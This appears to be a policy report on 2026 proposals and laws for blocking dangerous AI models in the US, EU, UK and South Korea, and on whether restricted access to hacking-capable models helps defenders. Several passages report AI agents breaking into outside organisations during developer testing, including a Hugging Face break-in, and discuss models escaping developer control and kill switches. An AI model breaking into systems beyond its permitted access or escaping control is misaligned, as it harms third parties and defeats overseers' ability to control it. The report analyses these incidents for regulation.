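On 10 September, a bipartisan AI safety bill looked possible within a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By the next day, the negotiators were disagreeing about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts. By 29 September, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators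 could introduce anything before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

President Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. The *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

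Advocacy groups tried to influence the Senate talks with a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. The 20 organisations that signed it included Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals also signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits and let states add stricter rules.

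The letter's demands did not specifically include a power to block models, but binding standards would make such a power easier to use fairly because developers would know in advance what they had to do. The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits and partly meets the demand for standards, but it would override state laws on the same subjects. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

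### Lieu's shutdown bill

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", a working way to shut a model down. In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it or to limit the model in some other way.

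Under the bill, CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. The second figure is twice the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum.

Requiring the switch in advance is a good idea, because an order is useless if the developer can't carry it out. That could happen if agents are running on many computers, including some the developer doesn't own. But a switch doesn't help until someone knows which model to turn off, and OpenAI needed nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would also give the difficult job of writing the rules to an agency that is already short of staff.

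### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, measured by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

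The standard of proof is demanding. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Explicit instructions matter in a close case, though a judge would probably consider that harm anyway.

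Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft provides for outside evaluators who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But these evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim also complains that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. However, the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

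Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as adding that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Cimino also wrote that the draft doesn't replace export controls or other national security powers, which seems inconsistent with a ban on suspensions by other agencies. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's section on state laws and says it is open to discussing the rest.

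Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it hard for the government to block or withdraw models after the government shut down two of its own in June. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has no models, also concluded from the June directive that officials had great influence over AI and few effective constraints on their power. So there are good reasons to involve a judge, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

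### Would the triggers have caught Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the model had caused no known damage and the company was voluntarily holding it back, so the government had little reason to block it. A better test of the government's powers is a less careful developer that finishes an equally capable model and gives four days' notice before releasing it to everyone without safeguards.

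The FRONTIER Act could probably stop this release. The Secretary would have to argue that criminals could use the model's exploits to cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident, which the NotPetya attack makes plausible. The bill only requires the risk to be present, so the Secretary wouldn't need evidence that anyone was planning an attack. A provisional order could arrive on Tuesday.

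The same wording also gives the Secretary a lot of freedom. If a dangerous model exists, the Secretary can nearly always argue that the risk is "present", so the word "imminent" adds very little. The definition also covers risks from storing a model, which could include theft of its weights. A Secretary could therefore have tried to restrict Mythos Preview in April despite Anthropic's precautions.

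The developer might reply that rival models already offer the same help, as security experts argued about Fable in June. The bill is unclear on this point. Its clause on cyber weapons covers only help that is not publicly available, which might exclude anything a rival's public model can do. But a separate exemption for public information does not cover information available only from general-purpose AI models.

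Anthropic's draft covers cyberattacks too, but Commerce would have four days to prepare a case and convince a judge. The judge might want evidence that somebody was about to use the model in an attack, and the developer could point to the defenders who would benefit from it. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, observes that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the draft's threshold. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the threshold is based on the damage a model could do, and an incident that caused little damage can still reveal a large risk.

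Lieu's bill might not cover the release at all, because a model that writes exploits when users ask for them is doing what they want, and nobody has lost control of it. CISA could add dangerous releases to the list of emergencies, but the bill fits escaped agents much better. The Senate draft is the hardest to predict. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so the draft might not cover a model whose main danger is hacking.

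Officials also have to know about the model. In this example the developer announces its plans, but another developer might not. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could see a very large developer's records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A smaller developer with an equally dangerous model wouldn't have a verifier, and the government might first hear of the model the day it was released.

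### Should the order or the judge come first?

Mowshowitz argues that officials should withdraw a dangerous model first and debate the decision afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. US workplace safety law, which Cimino also cited, is a partial precedent. Under that law, officials must go to a judge, but the judge can stop an imminently dangerous practice for up to five days before hearing from the employer.

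The main argument against acting first is that officials may be wrong or may have political motives. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill's written reasons and notices to Congress would make abuse easier to detect. But if officials privately threatened to issue an order and the developer gave in, there would be no order and Congress would receive no notice. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer wrote after the June directive that arbitrary use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

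The harm from a mistake depends on whether people are already using the model. Wrongly delaying a release by two weeks keeps a new tool from defenders, while wrongly withdrawing a model, as may have happened with Fable, takes away something hospitals and security teams rely on. Congress could therefore let the Secretary delay a release immediately, subject to a judge's review within two weeks, but require a judge to approve any withdrawal beforehand or within a few days. This would be faster than Anthropic's draft and harder to abuse than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days.

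### Secret evidence

The best evidence against a model may come from the NSA, which could have tested it on classified networks. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give the developer all the information on which an order is based, and it has no exception for classified material at the hearing. In that case, the Secretary would have to share classified information with the developer or leave out the strongest evidence. Large developers have employees with security clearances, but a small one might have nobody who could read the evidence.

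A judge could examine the evidence privately, as American courts already do when foreign groups challenge their listing as terrorist organisations. The developer couldn't point out errors in evidence it hadn't seen, but a security-cleared lawyer or independent expert could argue its side. This help would matter more under Anthropic's draft, because the judge couldn't defer to the Commerce Department on technical questions.

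### Can an order reach a copy?

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against a model also covers altered versions of it and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. A developer therefore couldn't get around the order by making a small change to the model and releasing it under a new name.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. It probably doesn't bind a stranger who downloaded the weights a month earlier, and it won't stop someone who steals them. A foreign company that had copied the model's abilities through distillation could also keep using them, especially if it had no offices or customers in the United States.

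For open-weight models, a blocking power is useful almost only before release. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this by treating the publication of a model's weights as a significant change that requires a new risk assessment, even if the model has been available as an online service for months. The developer would have to publish a report on the changed model by the day it released the weights. If the report came out that day, people could download the model before any official had read the report. A requirement to send the assessment to Commerce 30 days earlier would give the Secretary time to act.

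## How have legislatures outside the United States responded?

The European Union has had the power to block a dangerous model since 2 August 2026, while American proposals for such a power are still drafts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also demand access to the most advanced models and fine their developers. So far, it has publicly used only the mildest of its new powers, demanding information. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and got access through negotiation. Britain relies on a government institute that developers work with voluntarily.

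### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could seriously harm public health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, so the rules could still cover one that was unusually good at hacking.

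Developers of these models have had four main duties since August 2025. They must evaluate each model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* shows that the duty to assess covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The word "development" has become important in the dispute over the summer's break-ins.

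The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so a voluntary code of practice provides it. Developers who sign the code must always consider whether a model could help with cyberattacks. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. In California, a developer doesn't have to report stolen weights until somebody has died or been injured.

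Under the code, developers should also use qualified outside evaluators and send the AI Office any reports from them. The code mentions staged access as one way to reduce risk, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. The law still applies to Meta, which has to show that it complies in some other way.

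A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals with software flaws. Most of it applies from December 2027, but its reporting rules started in September 2026. A company that sells software in the EU must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The maker of the hospital booking program would have to report the missing ownership check if it knew that a thief was exploiting it to copy records. The law would not require an AI developer whose model found the same flaw to tell the maker.

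### What the Commission can do to a developer

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office's powers are meant to escalate. The office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself if those aren't enough, and finally order the developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

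The European Commission set out the procedure in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's testers can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for the same access as the developer's own employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logs that would show what they are testing. Among the American proposals, only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the government comparable access.

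The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The article on these interim measures sets no time limit, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days.

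Officials must show an apparent breach, not just danger, before they can issue an order, which gives developers some protection. But the duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad that officials could probably allege a breach whenever a model looked dangerous. The developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts.

Developers have more protection against fines. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted copies of other companies' confidential documents in the file, even if its employees can't. Congress could copy this arrangement for trade secrets, though the lawyers and experts would also need security clearances to read classified evidence.

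The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. It had 145 staff in July, but only 38 worked in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that the office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the EU's 2027 budget.

### What the European Parliament asked for

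Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) debated Mythos in the internal market committee on 6 May, within a month of its announcement. The committee had invited Anthropic, which declined because of the short notice. José Cepeda, a Spanish Social Democrat, pointed out that the AI Act doesn't cover military systems. Leïla Chaibi of The Left doubted that EU law could deal with open models that developers in China or elsewhere might produce within six to 12 months. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, was more worried about old software, which he said is "where hackers live", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

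Commission officials replied that the existing laws were good enough if governments carried them out. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Hans de Vries of ENISA told the committee advanced AI was "not security's doomsday", though he expected a few painful years. That month, 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, asking for ENISA to get access to Mythos.

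The whole Parliament debated the subject on 19 May at the request of the liberal Renew Europe group. The group's statement, *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), describes Europe as a "digital colony". Four groups, from the centre-right to The Left, wanted a new strategy against AI-powered attacks. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Greens group, said the EU should obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Groothuis wanted to turn ENISA into a task force on AI and to certify AI security tools so companies would know which to trust.

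Most of the MEPs quoted in Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* wanted better defences and more control over the technology for their own side, as did the House members who had seen Mythos six days earlier. Elena Kountoura of The Left was unusual among them in calling for limits on the models themselves. She said that models with offensive abilities must not be freely available without supervision.

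Four weeks later, Parliament voted 423 to 57 for a package of changes to the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Commission had proposed the package to simplify the law, and its version would have delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, including some in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The start date for enforcement against developers of general-purpose models didn't change.

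Anthropic did attend a public committee hearing on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a technical employee who had joined in April. MEPs complained that he was reading out his answers and might be unable to answer policy questions, according to SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*.

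Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, asked how Anthropic was keeping the model out of the wrong hands and preventing anyone from using it for "geopolitical gain". Greenberg said that partners in Anthropic's access programme had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg also expected competitors to have similar models within months. Anyone could check these answers later, unlike what Anthropic told House members in May.

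Some briefings in Brussels were private. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said in May that Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on technical details, according to Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow*. It is not clear whether any MEP has seen a demonstration like the one in Washington.

### The cybersecurity plan of July

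On 7 July Virkkunen presented the strategy that MEPs had asked for. The main actions in the Commission's plan were:

- a "blueprint" for how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, due by the end of 2026
- a secure platform, also due by the end of 2026, where hospitals, power companies and others can try out such models without risking their real systems
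- a European capacity to evaluate models, due in 2027
- a trial scheme to match important open-source projects with sponsors who can lend them staff or AI tools

The Commission's blueprint responds to developers choosing their own users. It is supposed to include criteria for different kinds of organisations, from water companies to researchers, and security rules for those that get access. The Commission also wants developers to tell it early about planned access programmes. But the blueprint creates no new obligations, so a developer can ignore it. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the plan as little more than recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies.

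The open-source scheme may be the most useful part. The Commission acknowledges that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which helps attackers.

The EU's capacity to evaluate AI models will arrive late. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and the Commission wants a European alternative. Until one exists, the AI Office will have strong legal powers to access models but will depend on a small pool of people who can test them properly.

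### Why did ENISA wait until September?

The European Commission tried for weeks in the spring to get access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In May, OpenAI offered the EU its own new cyber model. On 29 May, Anthropic met Commission officials in San Francisco and offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

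The US export controls of June then delayed access for Anthropic's foreign partners. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only a week earlier.

Bertuzzi reported in July that ENISA already had restricted access to Mythos, but that report may have referred to the offer or to the older Mythos Preview. In September, ENISA received Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. The difference in version probably had little effect on its tests, because the two models are similarly good at hacking. The safeguards could matter more, since they can lower a model's scores, but neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which ones were switched on.

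ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Mythos through "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The AI Act gives the power to evaluate models to the AI Office, not to ENISA (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore overstates the Act's role when it presents ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. The Act's new enforcement powers may still have made Anthropic more willing to agree.

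Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five months before ENISA began testing Mythos 5. By the time testing began, open-weight models may have nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, so European defenders who depended on ENISA's advice could have lost much of their head start.

### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

The Commission's first enforcement work under the new powers concerns AI agents that broke into outside organisations during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and demanded more. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that its requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

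Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report relayed by *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply. It excludes models that developers use for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened, so they can argue that the testing was research.

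The Commission has two good replies. First, developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from a model's development, and this duty would mean little if it started only after development had ended. Bloomberg's sources suggested that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Second, the exclusion covers models only "before" they reach the market, so a developer that tests a model it already sells can't easily claim that the model is still a prototype.

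The answer may therefore differ for each model. The case for the exclusion is strongest for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI built it only for internal research. Anthropic's case depends partly on when its models broke out. Anthropic released Mythos 5, for example, to selected partners on 9 June. If any were in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model was on the European market from that date, even though the public couldn't use it.

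The European Commission also said in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that its exception for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. That would help regulators act against a company whose staff used a powerful model for their everyday work. It would help less with a model used only in tests, because the passage is about models that developers have built into a working product.

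The same problem affects testing before release. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*, Virkkunen told journalists that developers must evaluate advanced models "before the models are placed on the EU market". Bertuzzi reports that technology companies dispute whether the rules apply that early. If the companies are right, the Commission might have to wait until a model is on sale to find out that it wasn't properly tested. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this uncertainty because its emergency orders explicitly cover development and internal use. The EU could amend the AI Act to cover these stages too.

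### The United Kingdom and South Korea

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has expert testers, but no law requires developers to cooperate with them. Parliament has not given the institute the power to demand a model or stop a release. Bertuzzi reports that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have preferred to work with the institute precisely because it lacks these powers.

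Under the voluntary approach, the institute published its tests of Mythos Preview in April, while the Commission was still asking for access. It also publishes enough detail for members of Parliament to question ministers about a model without a private briefing from its developer. But a developer that disliked the results could stop cooperating, and the institute couldn't make it fix a problem.

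The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, aims to protect essential services and extends security and reporting duties to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. In the hospital example, this bill could make an IT contractor report a break-in, but it would not make an AI developer report that its model could carry one out.

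South Korea's parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing to assess and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents, whether or not the systems can carry out cyberattacks. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is too small to influence a leading developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

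### When the developer is foreign

Congress can subpoena Anthropic's executives and documents because the company is American. Other legislatures have much less power over the people who know most about these models.

| | US Congress | European Parliament | UK Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it make a developer's executives testify? | Yes, by subpoena | No | In principle, if they are in the UK |
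| Can its members propose a law? | Yes | No, they can only ask the Commission to propose one | Yes, but the government controls most of the time for debate |
| Who can order a developer to withdraw a model? | The Commerce Department, if export controls apply | The Commission | Nobody has a dedicated power |

The European Parliament's main sanction against a company that refuses to attend hearings is to ban its lobbyists from the building, as it did to Amazon in 2024. British committees also have little power over foreign witnesses who refuse to attend. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before a House of Commons committee, which couldn't force him to travel.

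The EU's best leverage is its market. The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world if they offer their models in the EU, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that it can also cover researchers in the United States. A developer that wants European customers therefore has a reason to answer the Commission's questions, even if it ignores Parliament's invitations. MEPs can use this leverage indirectly by putting questions to the Commission. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen confirmed in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, that access to models would become mandatory where necessary from August.

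Control over market access gives the EU much less leverage when a developer doesn't plan to sell its model in Europe. The EU can't withdraw a product that isn't on its market, and threatening to ban Mythos probably wouldn't have helped ENISA get access to it. A ban would also take a model away from European hospitals and security firms without affecting an attacker who used it from another country.

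European lawmakers also have no control over what the US government does. After the US export controls, Dirk Gotink, a Dutch MEP, told the July hearing that the transatlantic partnership was perhaps "not as solid as we always expected it". The Commission's blueprint is supposed to include measures for the next time a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. These measures could help a hospital switch to another model quickly, but the replacement might be worse and would probably also be American or Chinese. The Commission wants to build European models as good as the leading ones, and estimates this would cost hundreds of billions of euros, most of which would have to come from private investors.

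## Do limits on access help defenders more than attackers?

Limits on access probably helped large software companies in 2026, because they could fix their own code before attackers had a comparable model. Volunteer-run projects gained much less. By November their maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and a Chinese model that wrote exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview had been free to download since August.

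The argument for limits has three premises:

- selected defenders get the model before attackers do
- they use the time to repair flaws, not just to find them
- attackers don't get an equally good model until most of the repairs are in place

If any of these is false, the limits mostly keep honest users waiting.

### Did defenders get a head start?

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. By July, partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because its survey covered only some partners. That estimate is unreliable because partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer.

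Some of this work didn't need a restricted model. Customers of Claude Security used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But Mythos Preview, which is restricted, did help defenders find more flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing it, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but Opus 4.6 had the first chance to find the easy flaws.

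The partners' important lead was over attackers who needed a model that would write exploits for them. The partners never had a lead over everybody, because within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking.

### How many flaws did they fix?

Outsiders can measure repairs only for open-source software, as the German analysis *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) points out. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without adding them to Anthropic's public count. The table compares that count in May and November. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quoted them at the time, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The May total for possible flaws comes instead from Anthropic's update that month.

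| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 650 new reports a month, and they fixed roughly 100 flaws a month. The number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to 4,500. If that growth was steady, maintainers fixed an average of about 3 percent of the open reports each month.

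The real repair rate is probably higher. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. Anthropic also said in May that it probably misses some patches that maintainers release without a public notice. But its estimate that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average is too low, presumably because the average can include only flaws that have already been patched.

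VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), only 15 of them since September. KIberblick traced the difference between this count and the figure of 629 to Anthropic's detailed ledger, which marks 217 flaws as "fixed". The larger figure is the better measure of repair because it covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch.

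VulnCheck also treats the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding, so the number is little evidence of what outsiders have found.

A shortage of people explains much of the delay. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic's new service scans projects for free and sends maintainers the results without human review, which is faster but leaves the checking to them.

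Checking vulnerability reports can be a lot of work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he analysed 34 of them and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic says that 94 percent of reviewed findings are real, but outside firms have reviewed only about a sixth of the total, so its figure and Stenberg's could both be right.

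Companies with paid staff can repair their own code much faster than open-source projects can. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). An "issue" may be much less serious than an exploitable flaw, but 18,000 is still far more than the 629 open-source patches.

### What is a six-month lead worth?

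In a hypothetical example, defenders know of 10,000 flaws when they get a restricted model, six months before attackers get an equally capable one. If defenders fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, about 5,300 are still open when attackers get their model (10,000 × 0.9⁶). If they fix 30 percent each month, about 1,200 are still open (10,000 × 0.7⁶).

| Lead | 3% fixed each month | 10% fixed each month | 30% fixed each month |
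|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,100 | 7,300 | 3,400 |
| 6 months | 8,300 | 5,300 | 1,200 |
| 12 months | 6,900 | 2,800 | 140 |

Defenders who fix flaws faster can manage with a much shorter lead over attackers. If they fix 30 percent of the remaining flaws each month, a three-month lead leaves about as many open as a ten-month lead at 10 percent. At 3 percent, roughly the rate for flaws Anthropic has reported in open-source software, even a year's lead would leave more than two-thirds open.

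The table doesn't show whether limits are better than immediate release, because wider access might speed up repair. Suppose releasing the model to everyone raises the repair rate from 10 to 30 percent, but gives attackers the model on the same day. One way to compare the policies is to add up the flaws open in each month after attackers get the model, so that a flaw that stays open for three months counts three times.

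| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Immediate release, 30% fixed each month | 33,000 |
| Six-month lead at 10%, then general release at 30% | 18,000 |
| Six-month lead at 10%, then continued limits at 10% | 53,000 |

In this example, temporary limits cut the exposure almost in half, but limits that continue after attackers have caught up increase it. The result depends heavily on how much faster repairs happen when more people have access. If maintainers are already overwhelmed, giving more people the model may produce more reports without speeding up repairs.

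The model treats all flaws as equally dangerous, although an attacker may need only one dangerous flaw. It assumes that programmers add no new flaws, but AI-written patches can introduce some, as The Hacker News points out. It also counts a flaw as closed once a patch exists, even if a hospital takes another month to install it.

The model also doesn't account for how few flaws attackers ever use. VulnCheck has identified 442 published flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, and it knows of attacks using only two of them. Attackers may have used others without anyone noticing, but thousands of open flaws won't necessarily lead to as many break-ins.

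### How soon could attackers get an equal model?

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and at first offered it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert's timeline dates the open-weight model to the same month (2026, in *Open Language Models*). That was less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It was also near the early end of the range implied by the British estimates of how far open models lag, and sooner than Anthropic had predicted in June.

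Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived." In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes another of these tests. A researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think unrestricted models are dangerous, but CAISI also identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

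GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with April's best model, but not with the summer's best models. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, equivalent to fewer than six of the test's 41 flaws. When the British and American institutes ran the same test in July, the strongest models averaged 20 of the 41. The two set-ups may have differed, but defenders with the newest models probably still had an advantage.

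From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it makes the flaw public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company gives no figure for how often this happens, but its decision is strong evidence that it no longer expects secrecy to give defenders a long head start. The shorter deadline will also put more pressure on maintainers, although Anthropic promises extra time for software that is hard to update.

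### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He didn't explain how the government knew this, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Moonshot had not answered CyberScoop's request for comment by publication. It said on its website that K3 still trailed Fable 5 overall.

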